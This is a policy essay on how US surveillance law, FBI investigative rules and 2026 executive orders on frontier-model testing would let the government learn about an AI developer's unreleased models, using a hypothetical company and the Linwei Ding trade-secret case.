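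Encryption protects a chatbot's users less than it protects users of an end-to-end encrypted messaging service, which holds only scrambled text and so has no readable messages to hand over. A chatbot has to process the user's actual words, so the company running it can usually read them at some point, and often stores them.

The government would learn little about Larkfield's research from any of this. The conversations would show what the official asked and how Heron answered, and any official in Washington could test Heron by opening an account. The internal-only model's users include British staff in London, but targeting them to find out what the model does would be reverse targeting. An engineer who knows only about Larkfield's research also has no information in a certified category.

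If Larkfield thought a directive was unlawful, it could challenge the directive before the FISA court. The government could ask the same court to order compliance, and the court could hold Larkfield in contempt if it still refused.

### One intercepted message

Suppose Larkfield's internal-only model is called Osprey, and a Chinese science attaché in Singapore uses an American email service. The NSA targets his account because he reports to Beijing on technology policy. He then writes to a colleague that a contact at Larkfield says Osprey now designs and runs most of the company's experiments.

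The email service supplies the message because the attaché's account is a target. If he and his colleague had both been in Beijing and used Chinese services, Section 702 would not have helped. The NSA would have had to intercept the message abroad under the President's order. As Just Security stresses, that order allows bulk collection without a specific target or court supervision.

An analyst then reads the message and applies the minimisation procedures, the court-approved rules on what an agency may keep and share about Americans. The news that a Chinese official has a source inside Larkfield is clearly foreign intelligence. The claim about Osprey is harder because it concerns a United States person and so must be *necessary* to national security or foreign affairs. The analyst could reasonably argue that judging how much the attaché has learned requires knowing what he learned, and the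 claim would probably stay in.

If the NSA writes a report, its policy is generally to mask Larkfield's name with a label such as "a named U.S. company," an example ODNI gives. Readers would learn that a named U.S. company has an unreleased AI model that designs and runs most of its experiments. Only a few American companies could have such a model, so a well-informed reader might guess which one. Masking protects a private citizen much better than an AI developer, because "a U.S. person" could describe so many more people.

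The report might give the model's name as well. Older NSA rules did not treat a product's brand name as identifying a United States person. The Defense Department's 2016 intelligence manual makes a similar exception and gives the Boeing 737 as an example. The current rule for Section 702 reports is less clear because ODNI quotes only part of the definition. That part covers names, titles, addresses and "other personal identifiers" but does not mention products.

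If the exception still applies, a report could name Heron while masking Larkfield, although anyone can look up who makes Heron. The argument for applying the exception to Osprey is weaker because Osprey is an internal codename, not a brand, but the name would mean nothing to most readers. An analyst who wanted to protect Larkfield would leave out both names, but the rules ODNI quotes do not clearly require this.

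A reader who asks the NSA for the masked name must need it for their work, and a designated NSA official must find that the minimisation procedures allow its release, for example because the name is necessary to understand the intelligence or judge its importance. The NSA then gives the name only to the person who asked. The White House official who was curious about Larkfield might receive the report, but could not get the name out of curiosity alone. Needing to find out which AI developer has a Chinese source on its staff would probably be a sufficient reason.

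All 18 members of the Intelligence Community must document unmasking requests under common guidance. ODNI does not list what the records must contain, but its counting rules show some of what agencies have to track. A request counts as new if it changes the names sought, the reports concerned or the people who will receive the names. Agencies must also report whether they approved or refused each request.

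The NSA can also disclose the name without any such request. It may include the name in the original report if readers need it to understand the intelligence, the company has consented, or the information is already public. It may also send the name to law enforcement if the message is evidence of a crime, and a Larkfield employee who passes secrets to Beijing may well be committing one.

Just Security adds the newer possibility that a language model with access to a set of intelligence reports could work out a masked identity from context, without an unmasking request or an obvious record. The model's answer might also be wrong, giving the name of one of Larkfield's rivals just as confidently. When the masked company is an AI developer, though, an experienced human reader could often work out the name too.

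### The official counts

ODNI publishes figures on masking and on searches of Section 702 data that use terms connected to United States persons, such as names or email addresses.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA reports from Section 702 that refer to a United States person | 4,028 | 3,944 | 4,043 |
| Of these, reports with a masked identity | 3,099 | 2,807 | 2,423 |
| Of these, reports with an openly named identity | 1,243 | 1,531 | 2,000 |
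| Identities in these reports that the NSA unmasked on request | 31,330 | 12,873 | 24,487 |
| Unmasking requests to all agencies, from any kind of collection | 10,693 | 12,613 | 14,174 |
| Requests approved at least in part | 9,757 | 11,796 | 13,380 |
| Search terms: NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| Search terms: FBI | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |

A report can contain both masked and open names, so the second and third rows add up to more than the first. The 2025 request figures exclude one agency, and the FBI's years run from December to November.

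The number of unmasked identities nearly doubled in 2025, which ODNI attributes to a single report on foreign hackers who were trying to get into critical infrastructure. The NSA's use of open naming, where readers don't have to ask for the name, has grown more steadily. In 2025 about half of its reports that referred to a United States person named at least one openly, up from under a third in 2023.

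Of the unmasking requests made in 2025, agencies approved 13,380 and refused only 239 outright. This could mean that officials ask only when they have a good reason, or that the reviewers are lenient. The totals count companies and people together, so they do not show how many of the names belonged to AI developers.

### The dispute over searches

Once the attaché's email is in the NSA's database, an analyst may find it by searching for "Larkfield". The procedures let agencies search for a company's name, but the analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and design it to avoid retrieving much else. NSA lawyers must approve a term connected to a United States person before anyone uses it to search the contents of messages. An FBI employee needs a written justification and approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice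 Department audits every such search afterwards.

An analyst who searched for Larkfield to learn how far it had automated its research could find the attaché's email, but the search would fail the first part of the test. An analyst could also find the email by searching for signs that Chinese hackers had broken into Larkfield. That search would probably pass all three parts if the analyst had specific evidence that the hackers were targeting the company.

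The agencies' best argument against requiring a warrant for such searches is that the searches help them warn victims. In one case the FBI used Section 702 data to discover Chinese attempts to hack an American transport hub, and alerted its network operators. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board considers searches especially valuable when an American may be the victim of a hostile foreign power. Its staff worry that paperwork and fear of punishment partly explain the steep fall in FBI searches since 2023, and could lead agents to miss real threats.

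AI developers are obvious targets for foreign hackers, so this argument applies to them more than to most companies. But warning victims accounts for a small share of what the FBI does with the data. ODNI estimates that in 2025 the FBI used 786 search terms mainly to protect the person concerned, and 3,934 about targets or subjects of its investigations.

Critics object that the government reads Americans' messages that it would have needed a warrant to collect directly. The FBI's record gives them good reason. Just Security recounts that the bureau searched the data for people arrested during protests and ran checks on political donors, and that the FISA court called its violations "persistent and widespread". According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, a federal appeals court in 2019 and a trial judge in December 2024 supported the view that these searches need a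 warrant or a recognised exception, but the FISA court has rejected it.

The FISA court's latest ruling, on 17 March 2026, has made the official counts harder to trust. The court renewed the programme for a year. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reported that the judge nevertheless objected to tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use to filter raw data. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, cites press reports that staff used such tools to look for Americans' communications without following the search rules. It argues that nobody audited these searches, so the FBI's apparent improvement proves little.

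The oversight board's staff thought the privacy risks of an earlier FBI filter were probably minimal, because it mostly narrowed down results that an employee had already retrieved. That may be true of what the employee could see, but it doesn't address record-keeping. If an analyst filtered a large batch of Chinese officials' messages for Larkfield's name and the tool did not log it as a search, an auditor would have no record of it to review.

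The court told the agencies to rebuild the tools so they follow the search rules, according to The American Prospect (2026). The Justice Department is appealing, CyberScoop reported. Officials have 180 days to review significant rulings for release, and that period ended in September for the March order. The order was still unpublished on 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

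A warrant rule would not necessarily stop the government from warning Larkfield. Consent is a recognised exception to the warrant requirement, so the FBI could ask the company for permission to search for its name. But the FBI would have to ask when it only suspected a threat, and some companies would refuse.

### The lapse and the renewal debate

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because too many members of Congress opposed renewing it. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that some Democrats would not renew it while Bill Pulte, President Trump's temporary choice, was running the Intelligence Community, and that some Republicans wanted a warrant requirement. Five days after the lapse, Trump refused to approve a renewal without an unrelated elections bill.

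Collection continued because the law keeps existing orders and directives in force until they expire. Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026) cites three people who said the court's approval runs until March 2027, and the Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March. Nobody has tested this arrangement in court, according to Roll Call, but there is a fairly close precedent. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FISA court held that directives issued under an earlier surveillance law remained in force after that law expired in 2008.

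In November 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA's director asked Congress to restore Section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan by Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Jim Himes, the Democrat due to chair the House Intelligence Committee after his party's midterm gains, also wants to act quickly and predicts "a very different 702" if Congress waits until next year. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups oppose using the defence bill and want a warrant rule. On 18 November negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include Section 702, and as of 4 December there were no reports of a later position.

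If Congress does nothing, the agencies could probably still collect the attaché's emails. The FISA court could approve an order naming his ministry as the target and his account as one the ministry uses. The agencies would lose more access to the communications of private foreigners, such as a businessman in Dubai who hears a lot about Larkfield but works for no government.

In June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to prepare other ways of collecting intelligence, including a draft executive order if necessary. An executive order could not easily replace the help of American providers, because agencies would still need FISA for taps inside the country. But it could encourage more interception abroad, where no court approves the procedures.

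### How much the NSA could learn about a developer

Even with Section 702 fully restored, incidental collection would give the government a patchy and unreliable view of Larkfield's progress. A developer with foreign investors and talkative staff would appear in the collected communications fairly often, while a more secretive competitor with a stronger model might not appear at all.

Anything the NSA heard would be second-hand. The attaché's contact may have exaggerated, or the attaché may have embellished the story to impress Beijing. "Most of the company's experiments" is also much less precise than a test score. Masking makes it harder to build a record over time, since an analyst at another agency who reads two reports about "a named U.S. company" may not know whether they concern the same company.

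The NSA could regularly get good information about Larkfield if a foreign intelligence service had already broken into the company. If Chinese hackers copied Osprey's test results every week and Chinese officials discussed them in accounts the NSA had targeted, the NSA would know almost as much about Osprey as Beijing did. But if the FBI warned Larkfield, the company would shut the hackers out and the reports would stop. To keep following Osprey's progress, the government would have to let China continue stealing the results.

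## The FBI and the theft of AI trade secrets

If Chinese hackers were copying Osprey's test results, the FBI would normally be the agency to warn Larkfield and investigate the theft. The FBI may do many things inside the United States that the CIA and the NSA may not. The Justice Department's 2008 *Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations* give the bureau three tasks at home: investigating federal crimes, countering threats to national security such as espionage and foreign hacking, and collecting foreign intelligence.

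Before the September 2001 attacks, the Justice Department kept criminal investigators and intelligence officers largely apart. The Attorney General's guidelines were meant to remove what remained of that separation. Under them, an agent does not have to label a case as criminal or intelligence, so a single investigation of a stolen AI model can use every power that applies to it. Caproni (2008), then the FBI's general counsel, told senators in *Attorney General Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations* that the new rules would help the bureau become a domestic intelligence agency that also enforces the law.

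The White House official who was curious about Larkfield would still gain little. When the FBI collects foreign intelligence unrelated to a crime or a threat, the guidelines require it to deal with United States persons openly and by consent as far as practicable. An agent given the official's request would first have to find a foreign connection, and would then probably call the company.

### Three levels of investigation

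The guidelines and the FBI's *Domestic Investigations and Operations Guide*, the manual agents work from, set three levels of inquiry. At each higher level, agents need stronger grounds and can use more intrusive methods.

| | Grounds | Main methods | Approval and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An authorised purpose, such as checking a lead or identifying likely victims of spying. No evidence against anyone is necessary | Public information, government records, interviews, informants, following people in public, subpoenas for the names behind phone numbers and email accounts | An agent can check a lead without approval. Broader assessments need a supervisor's approval |
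| Preliminary investigation | An allegation or information suggesting a possible federal crime or threat to national security | All lawful methods except wiretaps and physical searches that need a court order | A supervisor's approval. Six months, which senior officials can extend |
| Full investigation | Specific facts suggesting a possible federal crime or threat to national security | All lawful methods, including wiretaps and searches if a judge agrees | A supervisor's approval. No fixed limit. The FBI must notify the Justice Department's National Security Division if it is investigating a United States person over a national security threat |

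An AI developer that has done nothing wrong is most likely to encounter the FBI through an assessment. Agents may use one to identify likely targets of spying and their vulnerabilities. Larkfield is an obvious target, so an agent could ask its head of security who can access Osprey's weights and which employees foreign officials have approached. Larkfield could decline to answer, and the assessment would give the agent no power to demand the company's research records.

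Suppose an engineer then tells the agent that a colleague has been photographing screens late at night. That allegation is enough for a preliminary investigation, in which a grand jury subpoena can compel banks, airlines and Larkfield to produce records. If Larkfield's logs show that the colleague sent 900 files to a private account, the agent has the specific facts needed to open a full investigation and can ask a judge for a search warrant.

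The manual requires closer legal review of sensitive cases, such as those involving politicians, religious groups, journalists or universities, but it has no separate category for AI developers. A case about a professor who advises Larkfield might therefore get more scrutiny than a case about a Larkfield engineer.

The Justice Department does not appear to have replaced the guidelines in 2025 or 2026, but the Attorney General can redirect the FBI without replacing them. Bloomberg Law's *Bondi Orders FBI Extremism Intelligence Review with Antifa Focus* (2025) describes a December 2025 memo in which Attorney General Pam Bondi told the bureau to list groups whose acts might amount to domestic terrorism and to propose ways of disrupting them. In Lawfare, a former Justice Department lawyer who had worked on domestic terrorism wrote about leaving because the distinction between stopping real threats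 and policing belief no longer seemed to be observed. The memo does not concern trade secrets, but it is relevant to a company that has quarrelled with the administration, because the Attorney General can redirect the FBI and also writes the guidelines.

### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files in May 2022. He pasted their contents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. By May 2023 he had taken more than 1,000 files.

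The files described the internal design of Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. Weeks after the first uploads, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, and told its members they only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

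Google's security team noticed none of this until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. He had already resigned when Google learned on 29 December that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The company then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

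A grand jury first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The 2025 indictment raised this to seven counts and added seven counts of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each category of secret. Trade secret theft requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that prosecutors did not have to prove that a foreign government had sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News.

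In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. It cited Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme and evidence that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* explains that the judge's difficulty was with timing. Prosecutors had based the theft on uploads that ended in spring 2023, but their evidence of a plan to work with the Chinese state came from that autumn. On 20 August, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and left the theft counts in place. According to the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding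 acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that he must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction.

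Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car project, received an 18-month sentence in a case that involved no foreign government. He also agreed to pay more than $750,000 in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Even an obvious link to a foreign state does not make a defendant easy to convict. In July 2026 prosecutors permanently dropped a 15-year-old case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026).

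Ding's acquittal does not mean that the FBI was wrong to treat the case as possible espionage, because an investigation needs only facts that suggest a threat, not the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a conviction. But the ruling suggests that many people who steal AI secrets to get rich in China will turn out to be ordinary thieves, even after a long counterintelligence inquiry.

### What the victim hands over

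A company that reports a theft has to tell the government a lot about its security. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it, so prosecutors need evidence of those measures. The Ding indictment describes how Google logs file transfers, restricts sensitive documents to certain staff and limits network access for employees travelling to China, North Korea or Iran. It also describes an alert that warns security staff when an employee's badge and login appear in different places. The case exposed weaknesses too, including that a colleague could scan Ding's badge for him.

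The FBI also gets the stolen material. Its searches produced Ding's devices and the contents of two personal accounts. Courthouse News reports that the stolen material came to 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. Google supplied evidence and testified, and jurors had to review more than 100 of its documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Judges can keep trade secrets out of the public record during a trial, but the investigators and prosecutors still see them.

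An NSA engineer would have learned a lot from those files about how Google builds supercomputers, but very little about what its models could do. The indictment mentions Gemini, Google's best-known model, as an example of what the chips were for. In any spy case, agents see only what the thief took, so they would read Osprey's test results only if somebody had stolen them.

Prosecutors might still have a legitimate reason to ask about a model's capabilities. A trade secret must derive economic value from being secret, and that value can also affect the thief's sentence. If someone stole Osprey's weights, prosecutors could ask Larkfield what the model does and what it would cost to replace. They would need enough information to persuade a jury that the weights were valuable, which is much less than a full set of test results.

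The guidelines encourage the FBI to share information from national security cases with the Intelligence Community, the Department of Homeland Security and the White House. Grand jury evidence is normally secret, but federal rules let prosecutors pass on the parts that concern foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The NSA could therefore learn which of Osprey's results reached a foreign ministry, because that shows what the ministry knows. It would be much harder to justify sending the NSA results that never left Larkfield, and the NSA would need a basis in its own procedures for keeping them.

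FBI findings can also lead to action outside the courts. In October 2026 the State and Treasury departments sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, the Beijing start-up investor that had backed it. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) quotes a State Department spokesman connecting the sanctions to the FBI's investigation. The espionage acquittal did not prevent the sanctions, because the sanctions law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets, whether or not a government gains.

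The FBI won't know about a theft that the developer misses or doesn't report, unless another source reveals it. Google took 19 months to discover the first uploads, and it had far more money for security than a company like Larkfield would.

### The July 2026 hearing

On 21 July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that intelligence agencies were not doing enough to protect AI developers from spies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that the officials wanted the agencies to give this work more resources. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that a Chinese intelligence officer today would be looking at the companies that build the most advanced models. He said counterintelligence needed rethinking because governments no longer hold all the important secrets.

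H. R. McMaster, national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said that after 2001, counterterrorism drew people away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies and researchers in American companies. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that AI would change how agencies detect human spies. He also wanted much tougher action against chip smuggling. Seth Jones, a former Special Operations Command official, said that many states were poorly equipped to deal with Chinese spying.

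Defense One notes that the White House has told national security agencies to help safeguard advanced AI but has not set up a counterintelligence framework for it equivalent to the one for quantum computing. Recent executive orders direct the FBI and the Intelligence Community to protect quantum computing research from foreign spies.

David Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, gave the same committee a more detailed plan in separate testimony. He argues in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that Washington has no systematic way to recognise when a private company has become important enough for foreign spies to target, and tends to find out when the company wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in. Feith wants the Intelligence Community to lead a formal effort, with the FBI and several departments, to identify such companies. The government would then offer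 them classified warnings, a named contact, security assessments and help with vetting staff. Developers would have to meet serious standards for access, monitoring and incident response.

Most of this would fit the existing rules, because the FBI may already look for likely victims and the help would be voluntary. Identifying the companies would be harder to fit within them. To decide whether Larkfield had crossed Feith's threshold, somebody in government would need to know roughly what Osprey can do. A public record of large chip purchases might be enough to put Larkfield on a list. But if the Intelligence Community wanted to rank developers by the strength of their unreleased models, it would again be seeking information about Americans' domestic activities, which only the companies could readily supply.

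The witnesses were also concerned with keeping secrets from China, not with whether the US government knew them. More counterintelligence officers would make Osprey safer from theft, but the White House would probably know little more about its abilities than before.

### Using a theft case to study a developer

Suppose the FBI is investigating a real theft at Larkfield, and a senior official asks the agents to also find out how much research Osprey does. If the question has no bearing on the theft, they should refuse. The guidelines authorise investigating crimes and threats and collecting foreign intelligence, not satisfying an official's curiosity about an American company. The agents would also breach the guidelines if they opened or prolonged a theft case to satisfy that curiosity, or if they demanded test results that nobody had stolen and the case did not need.

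In practice the boundary is hard to maintain. An agent investigating a spy has to learn what the spy could access, and at a small AI developer a senior researcher can access nearly everything. One case can serve both criminal and intelligence purposes, so reviewers could not detect an improper motive from the case's label. The National Security Division reviews the FBI's national security work at field offices and headquarters, and its lawyers might ask why agents wanted Osprey's results. Larkfield would have little recourse, since the guidelines create no rights that a company can enforce in court.

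A company that cooperates can also limit what agents see. It can give them one employee's logs but refuse them a tour of the research floor unless they return with a subpoena or a warrant. It loses much of that control if it becomes a suspect. An allegation that Larkfield had lied to a federal agency about Osprey would describe a possible crime, which is enough for a preliminary investigation. Agents could then seek a subpoena for the test results, which would be evidence. This is probably the FBI's most direct way to learn about a model's capabilities, and it depends on a law that requires the company to tell the truth about them.

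### Suspicion of Chinese-born researchers

Investigations that focus on staff can unfairly affect people of Chinese origin. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute trade secret theft and economic espionage committed for China. According to California Insider's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Infrastructure Secrets for Chinese Ventures*, FBI Director Christopher Wray said in 2020 that the bureau was opening a China-related counterintelligence case "about every 10 hours".

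The Justice Department's China Initiative drifted from its original purpose of countering economic espionage. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases in 2021 and found that only about a quarter included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Its head of national security, Matthew Olsen, said that real security concerns had driven the cases, but that grouping them under one name had created a harmful perception of bias.

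Defenders of a hard line answer that the risk is real and that Beijing deliberately recruits people with ties to China. Mahmood (2026) told a House committee in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that about 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Mahmood argues that Chinese law leaves the Chinese citizens among them little choice but to help their government's spies if asked.

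A legal duty to help does not show how many people have been asked to help, or have agreed. Mahmood's main example, the Ding case, is also weaker than it looked in April. Mahmood testified that Chinese intelligence officers prompted Ding's thefts, but the testimony cites the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, which does not mention any such officers. In the acquittal ruling that MLex quotes, Chhabria found no sign that the people Ding worked with in China had government ties.

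Chhabria also had doubts about the prosecution's motives. In April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the charges go to trial, and in June 2026 he rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. Ding did steal the trade secrets, whatever led prosecutors to add the espionage counts.

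Google could have caught Ding earlier without considering his birthplace. He moved confidential files to a private account, hid a second job and had a colleague fake his attendance, all of which would have been suspicious in any employee. Feith likewise recommends that security teams look at access, conduct and undisclosed affiliations while protecting civil liberties.

Larkfield has a practical reason to prefer that approach, because about a third of its researchers are foreign citizens. If the security service visits an engineer's family in China, she may be the only person who knows about it. She is less likely to tell the FBI if she expects to become a suspect herself.

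## Executive Order 14409 and the NSA's access to models by consent

In a theft case, the FBI can see inside an AI developer only after something has gone wrong. Developers can also give the government access voluntarily when nothing is wrong, and since June 2026 a federal programme has invited them to do this with their most capable models. Under the programme, the NSA may, with the developer's consent, test a model that it could not lawfully obtain by spying.

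### What consent changes

Suppose Larkfield invites the NSA to test a new version of its chatbot Heron. Executive Order 12333 treats consent as a separate ground for collecting information, so the proviso on Americans' domestic activities, which limits foreign intelligence collection, does not apply. FISA requires a court order for surveillance, but an analyst who logs in with a password from Larkfield isn't conducting surveillance. The Fourth Amendment allows a search if the owner freely agrees to it.

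The NSA still needs a reason to access the models, and its defensive mission provides one, since a model that might break into government systems is an obvious thing for it to study.

Consent covers only what Larkfield offers. If Larkfield gives NSA staff an account for two weeks, they may test what Heron can do, but they may not copy its weights or read the company's research logs. The White House official who wants to know how much research Osprey does could not find that out from a test of Heron and would need Larkfield to volunteer the answer.

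### The order of 2 June 2026

Section 3 of President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, 60 days to create a test and a framework for sharing models.

The test is classified and measures how good a model is at hacking. The Director of the NSA decides whether a model meets the threshold for a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and the President's science adviser. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model scored.

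A developer cannot stop the NSA from labeling a model the agency can already use, such as one on sale. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that the NSA assigns the label through a test that developers can neither see nor contest. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. But the agency can hardly test an unreleased model without its developer's help, and the order attaches no duties to the label.

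The framework is voluntary. Suppose Larkfield suspects in February that its unfinished model, Heron, is very good at hacking, and asks the government whether it counts as a covered model. The NSA Director decides that it does. The order provides for government access up to 30 days before a model's release to "other trusted partners". Larkfield plans to release Heron to a few banks and power companies on 1 May, so it can give the government access from 1 April. In the meantime, Larkfield and the officials choose those partners together. The order sets no date for the public release.

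An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. Trump refused to sign it in May, hours before the planned ceremony, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks, and that narrow criteria could exclude some models. For example, a model that could help design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the order's criteria.

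The order makes access subject to protections for the developer's secrets. These protections cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, disloyal insiders, and how officials may use and disclose what they receive. The order leaves the details to the framework.

Under the final clause of Section 3, nothing in the section *authorises* a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, but the clause does not ban one. A later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models ten days later, so it did not breach the letter of the order. In any case, the President could not have created a general licensing system without authority from an existing or new statute, as Just Security argues.

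The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release, so the framework's timetable does not apply to a model that its developer never offers to anyone.

### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days later, Trump signed a companion directive on AI in defence and intelligence, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It treats foreign and American AI very differently.

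The memorandum instructs the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis" of foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. This does not require the consent of anyone abroad. For American AI, it instructs the Director, the NSA and the Defense and Energy departments to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the companies' technology, including against distillation. The agencies may warn companies about threats, help them vet staff and protect data centres, and join them in red-team exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

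This closely follows the legal distinction between foreign and domestic developers. The agencies may seek information about a Chinese AI developer's model, but they generally need Larkfield's consent to study its model, and the memorandum gives them a protective purpose that fits the NSA's defensive mission. If Trump had told the Director to collect intelligence on the most advanced AI wherever it was, agency lawyers would have had to exclude most American developers, because the memorandum applies only as far as existing law allows. Policy may explain the wording as well as the law does, since an administration that wanted developers' goodwill would be unlikely to announce that it meant to spy on them.

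The agencies could still learn a lot from the partnerships. An NSA engineer who advises Larkfield on guarding Osprey's weights has to know that Osprey exists, where the weights are and which staff can access them. In a red-team exercise, the engineer might also see what the model can do.

### The dispute over who should test

The government already had a civilian body for testing AI models when Trump signed the order. The Commerce Department had set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The center has now been renamed again, and NIST's page is titled *Center for Advancing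 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The Center works through agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, and the Center later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The original agreements gave the Center access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include every leading developer.

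Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that testing would take place in classified environments. By then the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Developers often supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions because a model's refusal to help build a weapon reveals little about whether it could.

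The Center took down its announcement of the new agreements three days after publishing it. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) cites the Washington Post's explanation that the White House was sensitive about it. The National Cyber Director had proposed putting a testing centre inside ODNI instead. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) describes a sharp split between Commerce officials and national security aides. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes another faction of aides, who thought any regulation would slow American AI.

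The case for involving the intelligence agencies rests mostly on their skill. Breaking into networks is part of the NSA's job, so it knows better than a standards institute what a dangerous hacking tool looks like, and it can compare what a model can do with secret techniques. Jim Himes, the House Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the best hacking tools, according to Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access*. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role.

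The Center already had relationships with developers and a head start in testing. Its mandate also covers biological and chemical dangers, which are not the NSA's speciality. Uren concludes that the intelligence agencies should help assess models but not be in charge of the process. OpenAI and others in the industry publicly asked for a civilian tester, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that voluntary testing by the Center needs no new powers, and that whoever inherits any new chokepoint will use it as a political tool.

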